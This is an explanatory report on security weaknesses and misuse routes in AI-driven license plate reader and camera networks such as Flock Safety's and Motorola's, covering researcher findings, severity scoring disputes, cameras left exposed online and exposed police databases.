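# Security failures in AI camera networks and how they lead to misuse

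## How networked camera systems collect, search and share data

An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera with software that reads the plate of each passing vehicle and stores the reading with the time, the place and an image. Police departments, cities, shopping centers and homeowners' associations mount them beside roads and at entrances. When thousands of these cameras feed one database, officers can search it from a desk to see where a given car has been, often across several states. Detectives use that history to find stolen cars, suspects and missing people. It would be just as useful to a stalker, a burglar or a government agency that the law bars from having it, so it matters who can get into the system and what stops them from misusing it.

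The largest such network in the United States belongs to Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that started in 2017. In August 2026 it reported more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, 20 billion plate scans a month and 140,000 active users, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the same month that about 7,000 law enforcement agencies use the network. These are the company's own numbers, but the network has clearly grown. When Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), described the company in March 2022, it had cameras in 1,400 cities and photographed a little over a billion vehicles a month. Growth has since fallen short of the company's hopes, and on December 2, 2026 Flock cut 391 jobs, about 28% of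 its staff, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

Flock's main rival, Motorola Solutions, bought the plate-reader company Vigilant Solutions and runs its own nationwide database. It sells fixed, portable and in-car readers, as well as software that adds plate reading to most cameras a customer already has. Axon, best known for police body cameras, sells an in-car reader called Fleet 3, and the Italian defense contractor Leonardo sells a system called ELSAG. Flock publishes more about its product than most companies do, so its system is the easiest one to use as an example of how a single car is tracked.

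### One car, from the roadside to the officer's screen

Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* describes a Flock camera as a small computer running a modified version of the Android phone operating system. The camera sends its pictures to the cloud over LTE, a mobile phone network, and can run on a solar panel (Flock Safety, 2025). Outdoor cameras used to be very expensive because they needed power and data lines. *Fast-Growing Company Flock is Building a New AI-Driven Mass-Surveillance System* (Stanley, 2022) describes how Flock set out to solve that problem with solar power, wireless connections and AI that sends data off the camera only when something significant comes into view. A side effect is that these computers hang on poles beside public roads, where anyone can walk up to them.

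When a car passes, the camera photographs it and software converts the image of the plate into characters. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, writes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026) that the company trains its models on plate designs from all 50 states, retrains them weekly, and attaches a confidence score to each reading. The software also records the car's make, type and color, and features such as a roof rack or a bumper sticker. The result is a detection, a stored record of one vehicle passing one camera.

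Although a single detection reveals very little, a few weeks of them can reveal trips to doctors and therapists, addiction support groups, places of worship and protests, as Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi pointed out in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission released by Senator Wyden's office (2025).

The software compares each new detection with hot lists, which are sets of plates that trigger an alert when a camera records them. The most important comes from the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's database of stolen cars and wanted people. Others come from state databases and the national clearinghouse for missing children, and police can add plates of their own. If the plate and issuing state both match and the reading has high confidence, nearby officers get an alert, typically within seconds. Officers are supposed to check the plate by eye before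 stopping anyone. Even when the plate was read correctly, an alert can be wrong if the list contains errors or is out of date. Flock refreshes the FBI's list at least once every 24 hours, so a car returned to its owner in the morning may still trigger an alert that afternoon.

Most cars match no hot list, and the system just stores their detections. To look one up, an officer logs in, types the plate number and picks a reason from a menu. The officer may also add a criminal case number, called a case code, but doesn't need a warrant. The system then shows where and when cameras have already recorded the car. A hot list covers future detections, and whoever adds a plate to one gets an alert each time the car passes a camera, until the plate is removed.

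Flock's software also records each search in an audit log, with the user's identity, the time, the plate and the stated reason. According to Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a copy goes permanently into the log of every agency whose cameras the search covered. The record of a search therefore remains long after the detections it returned are gone, and a records request in one town can reveal a search that an officer ran from another state. But the stated reason is only what the officer typed, so someone who enters "investigation" while checking on a former girlfriend leaves an entry that looks like thousands of honest ones.

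The last step is deletion, which happens when the retention period ends. Flock's default period was 30 days until the company cut it to seven in August 2026. The retention period limits how far back a detective or an intruder can search, but it doesn't limit hot lists. A longer period also leaves more data to steal. If every Flock customer kept detections for 30 days, the company's servers would hold about 20 billion of them at any moment. British police collect roughly 60 million reads a day but keep them for 12 months, according to The Next Web's *Flock Safety cuts data retention to seven days*. That comes to about 22 billion records, a similar total from less than a tenth as many daily reads.

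### What AI adds

Flock's main plate reader, the Falcon, can read the plate of a speeding car at night or in heavy rain. More importantly, officers no longer need a plate to search for a car. The software sorts cars by their looks, a feature Flock sells as "Vehicle Fingerprint", so an officer can search for any white minivan with bumper stickers. A newer tool takes requests in ordinary language, and Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* gives the example "dark SUV with rear bumper damage". The same page quotes a police operator in Elk Grove who used to look through as many as 6,000 results for the right car and now gets three.

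The same search box accepts descriptions of people. Flock Safety states that users can search for people only on video, not on plate readers. The company sells video cameras for this purpose, including the Condor, which can zoom in on people and follow them as they move. Police have searched for a "person on skateboard" and for people in particular hats and vests, sometimes across many hundreds of cameras at once, according to search data reported in 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. Another tool lets an officer select part of a city and have the video cameras there watch continuously for someone who fits a description. WIRED reporters found it in the code that Flock's website delivers to officers' browsers, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*.

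Police departments often assure residents that their camera systems don't use facial recognition. The *Flock Safety FAQs* from the police department in Addison, Texas, is a typical example. The assurance may well be accurate, but software that can pick out a red shirt and a tattoo can follow a person down a street without recognizing their face.

Other tools search for patterns of movement. The ACLU has described a "convoy search" for vehicles that often travel together, and an alert for suspect vehicles that turn up in several states. Flock is also testing a system called OS Investigate with a small group of police partners. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* reports that WIRED examined the system's ready-made prompts and found 14 that need no plate, name or physical description. An officer enters a place, a period and a kind of behavior, such as visiting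 three or more shops in three days, and the tool returns the vehicles or people that match. It can then attach names, addresses, relatives and phone numbers to a plate. Flock did not dispute the description but said that the features may change before any wider release. If Flock keeps them, anyone who steals or misuses an account will be able to get these personal details as well as a car's past locations.

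### Who owns the data and who can search it

Flock's customers subscribe for around $3,000 per camera per year, and the company installs and maintains the equipment. The customer owns the data under the contract, but Flock stores it on its own cloud servers. Each agency decides who gets a login, how long to keep detections, whom to share them with and how to punish abuse. No federal law governs these decisions, and state laws differ widely, so many of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies write their own rules.

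Langley has defended that arrangement, telling Forbes in 2025, "I don't think it's our job to police the police." Yet the company has more control than his remark implies. It chooses the default settings, which many customers will never change, and it can make a safeguard compulsory for everyone, as it did with several in 2026. The trade magazine Security Management observed that many of the new measures will work only if agencies enforce them.

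Homeowners' associations and businesses have the same kind of subscription. They can search their own cameras and let the police search them too, though Flock says private customers never get access to police data. Stanley objected in 2022 that a neighborhood group buying a camera for its own gate was in effect adding to a national police network.

Camera systems form a network when police departments share their detections. A department can share with one other department, with every agency within a chosen distance, or with its whole state. It can also join National Lookup, Flock's nationwide pool, which about three quarters of the company's police customers had done by August 2025. The pool is a lookup network, in which agencies that share their detections can search one another's. Members can search it only by complete plate number, so they cannot use it to look for all white minivans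 in the country. According to the letter from Senator Wyden's office, only agencies that open their own data may search nationwide. Flock Safety's *National LPR Network* counts more than 4,800 connected agencies in 49 states.

Once a city's police department joins the pool, its residents' privacy depends on the most careless department in the pool as well as on the local one. The city council may write strict rules, train its officers and check their searches every month, but thousands of other departments can search the city's cameras through accounts that they issue and supervise under their own rules. The city sees outside searches, meaning those by any other agency, only as lines in its audit log.

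### Four routes to misuse

Such a network can go wrong in four ways:

1. An outsider reaches a camera or a database.
2. Someone uses a stolen or shared login.
3. An authorized user searches for a private purpose.
4. Data pass to an agency that the law excludes.

Break-ins by outsiders are security failures in the narrow sense, because the system lets in someone its makers meant to keep out. The cause may be a vulnerability, a flaw in hardware or software that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. It may also be an exposure, meaning a camera, database or login that outsiders could reach, whether or not anyone is known to have done so. A careless setting can cause an exposure even when the product has no flaw.

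Stolen logins belong in the same category, because the software works as intended but the wrong person is using it. The standard defense is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity, so a thief who has only the password can't log in. Codes sent by text message are a weaker form of MFA, since criminals can intercept them or trick users into giving them away. Stronger forms, which the US government's cybersecurity agency calls the "gold standard", resist such attacks. Flock left MFA optional until August 2026, when it became mandatory for all users.

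Flock Safety's *Controlled Access for Everyone* sums up the rule as "No shared logins". An officer who lends out a password has let the other person in, so sharing a login is mainly a failure of access control, which governs who may use a system and for what. MFA makes lending harder because the account's owner has to approve each login from a new computer, but the owner can still choose to approve the borrower's login. The audit log will then name the owner instead of the person who used the system.

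Insider misuse, or searching for private ends, is entirely a failure of access control. The account and password are valid and only the purpose of the search breaks the rules, so encryption and multi-factor authentication don't prevent it. Issuing fewer accounts, requiring a reason that someone can verify, and having a supervisor read the log can help.

Whether an agency may have the data can depend on which state the camera is in. Since 2024, Illinois law has forbidden agencies from other states to search its cameras for immigration enforcement, abortion or gender-affirming care. California does not allow sharing across state lines, and Flock has switched off National Lookup there. In some other states, local police may lawfully help federal agents with immigration cases. An excluded agency can still get the data if an administrator has left a sharing setting too broad, or if an officer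 with access runs a search at its request. Such a search is also a failure of access control, although it need not involve bad faith, because the officer may be obeying one state's law while breaking another's.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

- Security tests, in which researchers examine a camera or its software, answer what an intruder would be able to do. Whether anyone has done it is a separate matter.
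- Reports of exposures answer whether a door stood open in practice. They seldom establish who else came through it.
- Court and disciplinary records answer what a particular person did with access and what it cost the victim. They cover only people whom somebody caught, so they cannot give a rate.
- Search logs answer who searched, how often and with what stated reason. The website Have I Been Flocked has gathered them through records requests to more than 6,500 agencies, and its organizers warn that the data are incomplete and often redacted.
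- Official audits, in which a reviewer compares searches with case files or with the law, answer how many searches had a documented and permitted purpose.
- The results of new safeguards answer how much earlier supervision had missed. The main example is Audit Assistance, Flock's software that flags unusual searches for a supervisor to review.

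## Security tests of the cameras and their software

Jon Gaines, an independent security researcher, bought Flock devices on secondhand marketplaces and examined how hard they were to break into. He published the results in a white paper, *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem*, on November 5, 2025. The paper covers plate readers, gunshot detectors and the small computers, called compute boxes, that do AI processing for them.

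The first public edition of the paper lists 45 vulnerabilities, of which 22 had received a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Six days later, Gaines released a new version with 51 findings, which is why other accounts give that number. The number with CVEs was still 22, another eight were waiting for one, and the remaining 21 had none. A finding without a CVE can still be a real weakness. An outdated operating system, for example, wouldn't normally have an entry because the catalogue lists specific flaws.

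### What the flaws could lead to

The most serious flaws concern authentication, the check that a user or program is who it claims to be. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-59403 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the application that handles the camera feed on several Flock models accepted administrative commands without a login. Someone on the same local network could have interrupted the camera, read its internal logs or taken control of it. Flock has also acknowledged "hardcoded" credentials, meaning passwords or keys written into the software. If every device of a model has the same credentials, someone who extracts them from one camera may be able to use them elsewhere.

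Other flaws come from missing encryption. Flock's plate readers stored program code in readable form, and one application contained a readable secret for a login service, according to vuln.today's *CVE-2025-59406* (2025). Readable code makes other flaws easier to find, though it doesn't reveal anyone's movements. A readable secret is worse, because an outsider may be able to use it to pose as the real application.

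Gaines also found components that their makers no longer support. Flock's first-generation Falcon cameras run Android 8.1, which Google has not updated since 2021. Any security hole found since then stays open unless Flock writes its own fix.

The last group concerns debug access, which engineers use to get into a device while they build and test it. Some of Flock's devices still had it when Gaines got them. A person holding the camera could use it to copy the storage or replace the software. By controlling the software, they could in principle also change what the camera reports, which matters when police stop cars because of an alert.

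In an interview for The Security Ledger's *AI Surveillance* (2025), Gaines and Benn Jordan, a YouTuber who worked with him, blamed cost-driven design, outdated software and weak controls. The same kinds of flaw have turned up in a competitor's product. On June 13, 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) published an advisory on Motorola's Vigilant plate readers. It described seven vulnerabilities, including missing encryption and poorly protected credentials, according to EFF's *New ALPR Vulnerabilities Prove Mass Surveillance Is a Public Safety Threat* (2024). SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could use the vulnerabilities to get around the login and reach sensitive information.

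The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found that 80 California agencies, most of them using Vigilant equipment, collected more than 1.6 billion plate scans in 2022. It argued that nobody should collect more personal data than they can protect, and that few police agencies have the staff to protect this much. A Motorola security specialist had written in a police magazine that month that public safety agencies often struggle to recruit and keep experienced cybersecurity staff. By EFF's count, researchers had found major flaws in plate readers at least three times in a decade.

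### The argument over physical access

Gaines had contacted Flock early in 2025, months before the white paper. The company responded in May with *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* (2025), which acknowledged four types of flaw, including the hardcoded credentials and the debug access. Flock said that none was material, because an attacker would have to get hold of a device and know how to debug it. It added that even then the attacker would find no footage, because cameras delete their images soon after sending them to the cloud. Flock saw no need to repair the cameras already on the street, though it promised software updates and safer factory settings for new ones.

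After the white paper came out, Flock Safety (2025) repeated that exploitation would require physical access and added that it would take "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware". Chris Castaldo, who became Flock's security chief at the end of 2025, responded in a March 2026 post, *Flock Safety Cybersecurity*. He called the findings legitimate but of low severity, and put the risk to customers near zero. He wrote that Flock's own staff had already found all of them and had either fixed them or scheduled fixes for 2025. He also argued that the tested camera had never gone to a customer and so had missed automatic updates that would have made most of the findings moot.

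That last objection is a good one, since a camera that has missed every update is poor evidence about the cameras in use. H.C. van Pelt, who writes for the website Have I Been Flocked and is one of Flock's harshest critics, accepts it up to a point. But van Pelt replies in *Trust Me, Bro* that Flock has published nothing that lets anyone check which flaws it fixed, or when. Flock says it writes its own security patches for the old Android version. Van Pelt answers that parts of the system belong to the chip maker Qualcomm and aren't open source, so Flock can't patch them itself.

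The two men also disagree about whether Flock told its customers. Van Pelt claims that the company disclosed nothing until November 2025. That can't be right, because the alert dates from May and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-47824* (2025), a Spanish government record of one of the flaws, dates from June. But a public alert isn't the same as notifying each customer, and the Iowa Department of Public Safety confirmed that it had received no notification from Flock.

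The critics say physical access isn't much of an obstacle. Have I Been Flocked's *Federal Insecurity* puts the requirements at "YouTube and a ladder". In September 2026 a hacker group called stegan0gram showed that this was roughly true. The group pulled down a Flock camera from above a road, copied almost all of its data and shared the files with 404 Media and the nonprofit Distributed Denial of Secrets, which passed them to WIRED. *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an unencrypted part of the storage contained an encryption key that unlocked much of the video and many of the still images. Much of the most sensitive storage stayed encrypted. The camera had photographed 50,200 vehicles in 21 days. TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) put the number of images at 1.6 million.

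Flock Safety told customers in a notice that it could not verify the claims about the data. It confirmed that the camera came from a police customer and had a vulnerability that the company's 2026 security test had found. Flock said it had since patched the flaw, but gave no date.

So the company was wrong to say in 2025 that a thief would find no footage, and it can't explain this case by saying that no customer had ever used the camera. Another part of its defense has held up better. An outside expert interviewed by Sinkewicz (2026), in *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy*, said that the theft did not breach Flock's cloud network. Flock Safety has also told local officials that its cameras are not connected to each other, so access to one doesn't give access to the rest. If so, someone who steals a camera gets a few weeks of traffic footage from one spot. That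 would be of little use for tracking a person across a state, but it could show a burglar when the residents of one street are away.

The physical access argument also applies only to the hardware. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that Condor video cameras were open to the internet, so people could watch their video without physical access to the cameras.

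### What a severity score measures

Castaldo rated the findings "low" without naming a scale. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores below 4 are low, 4 to 6.9 medium, 7 to 8.9 high, and 9 or above critical.

A CVSS base score combines two measures. The first is how easy the flaw is to exploit, based on where the attacker has to be, how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an existing account, and whether a user has to be tricked into helping. The second is the damage to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps working). In the standard case, the formula adds the two and rounds up to one decimal place.

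Flock's flaws vary widely on this scale. The readable program code scores 2.0, according to INCIBE, and the missing login on the camera application scores 9.8, according to vuln.today's *CVE-2025-59403* (2025). In June 2026 the tracking page *Flock Safety Vulnerabilities* listed 15 published CVEs for the company, with an average score of 5.6. Castaldo's "low" is therefore right for some of the flaws but not for the published set as a whole.

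The 9.8 is open to question too, because it assumes that an attacker could strike from anywhere on the internet. The official description of the flaw places the attacker who takes over the camera on the same local network. Changing that one assumption in the formula, and leaving everything else alone, gives these results:

| Where the attacker has to be | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on the internet (the official score) | 9.8 | Critical |
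| On the same local network | 8.8 | High |
| Already able to run commands on the device | 8.4 | High |
| Physically at the device | 6.8 | Medium |

Damage adds about 5.9 points to the score in every row, while ease of attack adds between 0.9 and 3.9. Based on the official description, 8.8 looks like the fairer score. Even if Flock is right that an attacker must physically handle the camera, the flaw still rates as medium severity.

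The readable login secret shows the same effect. It scores 6.2 (medium) because the raters assumed that an attacker needs local access to the device. If an attacker could reach the device over the internet, the formula would give 7.5 (high). Much of the disagreement over severity is therefore about how an attacker would get to the camera.

The formula also leaves out how many cameras have a flaw and whose data they hold. A base score is the same whether the company has sold ten cameras or 120,000, and whether a camera faces an empty parking lot or stands outside an abortion clinic. The scoring system lets an organization adjust a score for its own circumstances, but the public databases normally give only the base score. Each flaw is also scored separately, although an intruder may combine several. For example, the readable code that scores 2.0 could help someone find the flaw that scores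 9.8.

Scores cover only flaws in the product, so insider misuse isn't scored. A city can learn very little about that danger from a camera network's low scores.

Van Pelt calls Castaldo's ratings "vibe-based" and earlier made the same complaint about the auditing in Dunwoody, Georgia. Van Pelt considers many of Gaines's findings high severity under the Justice Department's rules for criminal justice data, which govern much of what Flock stores.

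### The Bishop Fox test

A penetration test is an attack that a company orders on its own systems to find weaknesses before someone else does. Flock hired the security firm Bishop Fox to run one between January 12 and March 27, 2026. Flock Safety (2026) announced the test in February and promised to communicate the results transparently.

Bishop Fox had far more access than Gaines did. Flock gave Bishop Fox's testers all of its source code and let them examine the cloud servers, mobile apps and police software as well as the cameras, gunshot detectors and compute boxes. An outsider can't lawfully do most of this without Flock's permission. *Holding Ourselves to the Highest Standard to Protect Community Data* (Castaldo's post of February 2026) sets strict conditions for that permission, requiring testers to have professional credentials and liability insurance, pass background checks and sign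 a confidentiality agreement. Castaldo justifies them by saying that a careless test could corrupt evidence in a criminal case. The conditions are reasonable for live police systems, but they mean that the testers with the most access can publish only what their contract allows.

*Flock Security Testing 2026* (Castaldo, 2026), a summary Flock published on September 22, reports that Bishop Fox found 36 issues, two of them critical and seven high. Flock fixed those nine, and Bishop Fox retested them to confirm the repairs. The retest is valuable because it gives the public an outside firm's confirmation, at least as Flock reports it, that specific repairs worked. Flock also maintains the equipment itself, so its customers don't have to install anything.

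The summary doesn't describe the two critical flaws or name the products that had them. Its numbers are also inconsistent. The issues it lists by severity add up to 28 instead of 36, and 25 of those are listed as fixed, although Castaldo puts the total fixed at 24. The other eight issues may be minor observations that nobody rated, but only customers can download the full report and the retest. Companies often keep such reports private because the details could help an attacker, but Flock could have named the type of each serious flaw and the product affected without helping attackers much.

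Two of the published results relate directly to Gaines's work. Flock has added Secure Boot to its older plate readers, which checks at each stage of startup that the next piece of software is genuine. Castaldo writes that this closes a publicly reported flaw that let someone with a stolen camera get at the images stored on it. In May 2025 the company had said that such a person could not get any footage.

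The other finding was the outdated Android system on the first-generation Falcon, which Bishop Fox rated a medium risk. Flock considered replacing the hardware but accepted the risk after concluding that it could keep the cameras safe with its own patches. Outsiders have no way to check whether it can.

Van Pelt has questioned Bishop Fox's independence because a man who co-founded another organization with Castaldo sits on the firm's board. Castaldo says Bishop Fox has no incentive to produce favorable results, because its reputation depends on rigor. The nine serious findings make a whitewash seem unlikely. A bigger problem is that the public has to rely on the tested company's own account of the test.

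Castaldo wrote that no outsider accessed customer data or systems "as a result of this testing", and that none of the findings had led to such access. Three days later, according to *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* (van Pelt, 2026), Flock's lawyers sent a demand letter to Joshua Michael, accusing him of using an exposed access key to take confidential data belonging to Flock and its customers. Michael had told Flock about the key in November 2025, and the company had closed the hole in December, before Bishop Fox started. Both of Castaldo's statements can therefore be literally true, but a reader of the summary would hardly have guessed that anyone had taken data.

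The data were the names, types and locations of customers' devices. Morales (2026), in *Flock seeks to have security researchers' map of Flock cameras taken down*, put the number of camera locations at 335,701. Flock told customers that the exposure included no plate images or video. It also said that it had seen no sign of unauthorized access until the map appeared online in September 2026, about ten months after Michael used the key. The weight of that second statement depends on how well Flock could have detected such access.

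### Who reports the next flaw

Flock published a new vulnerability disclosure policy in August 2026. Kapko (2026) reports in *Flock can now issue CVEs for its own products* that the policy invites outsiders to report flaws but forbids them to test live customer systems, open investigative data or carry out physical attacks. The policy doesn't offer a reward. Castaldo wrote in March that Flock paid researchers through a bug bounty program, but Kapko reports that the company had no paid program by October. Flock also reserves the right not to publish a flaw if it decides that disclosure would endanger police or the public.

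In October Flock became a CVE Numbering Authority, one of more than 550 organizations that can issue entries in the public catalogue of security flaws. It can now assign CVEs to flaws in its own products, write the descriptions and usually set the severity scores. Many software companies have the same authority because they know their code, can confirm a flaw quickly and can say which versions it affects. Castaldo said the change would speed up the response to researchers and prevent duplicate entries.

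It also lets Flock, which has called its flaws immaterial, decide how serious the next ones are. Zach Edwards, a security and privacy researcher, told Kapko that companies in this position are "essentially grading their own homework". Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, thinks the arrangement can work if the entries are accurate and detailed enough for cities and police departments to track their risks. She worries more that Flock could use its right to withhold to keep embarrassing flaws out of the catalogue. In early October Flock's advisories page had no entries, and the existing CVEs for Gaines's findings, including the two rated 9.8, showed no fixes, according to van Pelt.

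It is harder to establish whether anyone has used these flaws. CISA keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and in June 2026 none of Flock's 15 published CVEs was on it. This is only weak evidence that the flaws have not been used, because CISA can list a flaw only after someone has noticed an attack. The public learned about the stolen camera because the hackers went to the press, and about the copied map data because Michael put them online. None of these records would show a theft by someone who copied a camera's storage and kept quiet.

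## Cameras left open online and stolen police logins

On December 22, 2025, 404 Media reported that Flock had left at least 60 of its Condor cameras open to the internet without a password. These cameras film people, so the exposure affected pedestrians more than drivers. For part of December, and perhaps for longer, anyone who knew where to look could watch live video of people in parks and parking lots and download the last 30 days of footage. They could also open an administrator's control panel to read log files, run diagnostics and change settings.

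Benn Jordan found the feeds and shared the details with Jon Gaines and 404 Media. A reporter then stood under one of the cameras in Bakersfield, California, and waved. The wave appeared on the reporter's phone, and colleagues hundreds of miles away saw it too. Jordan filmed himself in front of several more cameras on the Peachtree Creek Greenway, a bike path in Brookhaven, near Atlanta. 404 Media also read Flock's contracts with cities and matched a handful of the pictures to real places. This evidence leaves little doubt that the feeds were live and came from Flock's cameras. The total of 60 is less certain, because nobody visited every camera. Flock called the number "very small" but did not give a figure.

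A camera on the greenway zoomed in on a man on rollerblades and followed him. Minutes later he appeared on a second open camera further along. When he stopped underneath it, the picture was sharp enough to show that he was watching rollerblading videos on his phone. Other cameras showed a woman walking her dog, Christmas shoppers loading their cars, and children on a playground with no adult in sight.

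The archive was probably more dangerous than the live picture, because a month of video can show when a person is likely to be in the same place again. Jordan could tell that one woman walked alone on a forest trail at 7 p.m., according to WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach*. He also identified particular people from the footage, and called the feeds "Netflix for stalkers". Jason Hunyar, who lives in nearby Dunwoody, recognized the greenway in Jordan's video as a place where he and his pregnant wife go for walks. He described "an unsettling feeling" in Atlanta Community Press Collective's *‘Communities are watching’* (2026).

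### What Flock admitted and what it disputed

A day after the story, Flock Safety published *Update on Limited Condor Device Configuration Issue* (2025). The company said that a page meant only for troubleshooting had been "temporarily accessible" online, that it had fixed the problem, and that no plate readers were affected. In an email to police departments, which WPTV obtained through a records request, Flock explained that the cameras belonged to a group it was using to test connections with mobile phone carriers. These test cameras were filming real streets and playgrounds.

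Chris Castaldo, Flock's security chief, described the repair in a March 2026 post that van Pelt quotes. The carrier corrected a network setting, and Flock changed the troubleshooting page so that technicians have to log in with a username and password. Flock had meant the page for a technician standing at the camera and had relied on the carrier's network to keep everyone else out, so when the carrier's setting was wrong, the page had no other protection. Van Pelt adds that the carrier's own employees could have watched the video even with the right setting. That seems to follow from the design, though there is no evidence that any of them did.

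Flock also said that the page did not allow "camera control". It may have meant that outsiders couldn't steer the cameras, which would be compatible with 404 Media's account. The reporters described changing settings and watched cameras zoom by themselves. OECD's *Flock Safety AI Cameras Exposed, Leading to Widespread Privacy Breaches* (2025) goes further, stating that anyone could control the cameras, but software wrote that summary from press reports, so it adds little to them. WPTV reported that outsiders could delete video. If so, the exposure threatened evidence as well as privacy, and Flock's public statement does not address it.

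The company's broadest claim was that "No sensitive or confidential information was accessed or accessible." It argued that the video was comparable to what anyone can see from a public road. That is true of any single moment, but a person standing by the road can't zoom in on a stranger's phone from a pole, watch dozens of places at once, or go back over the past month. Reporters and researchers outside the company watched the video, so its claim can be true only if a month of playground footage isn't considered sensitive.

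Cities learned little more than the public did. Flock contacted the police in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the same week Jordan published his video. Nieland (2025), in *Vendor error ‘exposed’ some Cedar Rapids police cameras*, reported that at least one downtown camera was affected, but it was unclear how many others were or how long they had been open. In Florida, the Vero Beach police told WPTV that the exposure did not involve them, and every other municipality the station asked declined to say.

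Castaldo complained that Jordan had not told Flock about the problem before releasing the video. Van Pelt accepts that this is probably true but defends it on the grounds that Gaines had reported flaws in early 2025 and seen no fixes months later. Warning the company first would normally be safer for the people on camera, since more than a million viewers have now seen the video. Flock's leadership also gave its customers a misleading picture of the critics. Garrett Langley, the chief executive, wrote to a police chief in Virginia that the company and its police partners were "under coordinated attack" from activists who wanted to defund the police, but the cameras were open whatever Jordan's politics were.

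### Plate readers that broadcast their readings

Motorola had a similar problem eleven months earlier. Matt Brown, who runs the security firm Brown Fine Security, bought a used Motorola plate reader, the Reaper HD, and found that anyone on the same network could see its video and plate data without logging in. Police normally put such cameras on a private network, but Brown then discovered that many were on the open internet, according to 404 Media's *Researcher Turns Insecure License Plate Cameras Into Open Source Surveillance Tool*. He and others found roughly 170 open streams.

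These streams gave outsiders less to look at than the Condors but were easier to use for tracking. Someone who wants to follow a person through ordinary video has to watch it or run software on it, but the Motorola cameras had already read the plates and were sending out the results with the pictures. Will Freeman, who created DeFlock, a public map of plate readers, wrote a program that turned the streams into a spreadsheet of cars near Chicago, listing each car's plate, make, model and color and the time it passed. Freeman said that ten open cameras at well-chosen spots in one city would be enough to follow people's regular movements. An outsider could in effect build a small plate database without breaking into the police one, and no retention period would apply to it.

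Motorola said that it had stopped selling the Reaper HD in June 2022 and that the cameras were safe in its recommended configuration. It blamed customers who had changed their network settings, and said it was helping them change the settings back and preparing a software update. That explanation may well be right, but Motorola's cameras had the same weakness as Flock's. Both gave their data to anyone who could reach them, and one wrong setting, made by a customer in Motorola's case and a carrier in Flock's, let everyone reach them. Brown noted that moving the cameras back to a private network would still leave them open to anyone who got into that network.

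Both companies had reason to expect that this could happen. In 2015 EFF, building on work at the University of Arizona, found more than 100 plate readers open to the internet in Louisiana, California and Florida. EFF wrote in 2024 that outsiders could watch live video, copy data and in many cases manipulate the controls, and that one camera could have been used to spy on students at the University of Southern California. Some of the agencies fixed the problem after EFF warned them. EFF did not report that a criminal had copied any data.

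### When the database itself is open

An open database can reveal more than an open camera because it can cover a whole city. In April 2020, The Register, a British technology news site, reported that the control page of the plate-reading system in Sheffield, northern England, needed no password and gave access to about 8.6 million records of journeys. Sheffield City Council and South Yorkshire Police called this unacceptable and took the system offline. They said that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had come to harm.

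A larger case is harder to judge because the government disputes most of it. In December 2025 TechCrunch reported that parts of Uzbekistan's national road camera system were online without a password. The security researcher Anurag Sen had found millions of images and videos there, along with detailed vehicle movements and exact camera positions, according to Kun.uz's *Interior Ministry responds to reports on alleged vulnerabilities in road camera platform* (2025). The system came from Maxvision, a company in Shenzhen, China. The Interior Ministry replied that its systems had passed a three-stage security assessment and that drivers could see pictures of their own violations only through a private link on the fine notice. The ministry was mostly defending the website for paying fines and did not address what Sen had found.

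The road police responded more fully at a press briefing. They said that Sen had come across a test server with "simulated materials" and no personal data, and that the system doesn't track drivers, the Tashkent Times reported. They also pointed out that TechCrunch had mentioned about 100 cameras, while the country has more than 5,000, so Sen had evidently not seen the entire network.

The rest of the police's answer is weaker. They acknowledged that the server held photographs of vehicles, and their claim that it held no personal data depends partly on their view that a plate number isn't personal. They said an investigation had found no vulnerability, but also that they had since secured the test server and the systems connected to it. A trial on the server typically lasts ten days, yet Qalampir.uz's *Unresolved major problem* reports that the cameras were open for four months before anyone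 acted. Most likely, a real but limited part of the system was open. Sen saw the data, and none of the three Uzbek outlets reports that anyone stole it.

Outsiders definitely took data in two earlier American cases. In 2019 hackers stole pictures from Perceptics, a company that supplied plate readers for US border crossings, and plates and images of travelers ended up on the dark web, according to 404 Media. Perceptics had copied the pictures to its own network without the border agency's permission or knowledge, so the agency's own security did little to protect those copies. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later counted about 184,000 images of travelers' faces among the stolen files and found at least 19 of them online.

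The other case involved Verkada, a California company that sells internet-connected security cameras. In March 2021 hackers got into its systems and could reach about 150,000 cameras in places such as hospitals, schools and jails. Verkada's investigation concluded that they had viewed video or images from 97 customers. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company didn't notice the break-in until the hackers told the press. In 2024 Verkada accepted an order that requires it to run a security program and have outsiders assess it. It also paid a $2.95 million penalty for unlawful marketing emails.

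### Why nobody knows who else looked

Verkada could give a figure like 97 because the hackers had gone through its central system, which recorded what they did. The owner of an open camera usually has much less information. A system that requires a login can record which account watched which video and when, but an open camera has no accounts to record and can identify visitors only by network address. That address may belong to a phone company or a service that hides its users. Many devices soon overwrite even these records because they have little storage.

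Flock's audit log records searches, so it would not have shown a stranger watching a Condor camera directly. 404 Media saw the cameras' log files, but Flock hasn't said whether they listed visitors. Copying a video also leaves the original in place, so the owner sees nothing to suggest that someone else has it.

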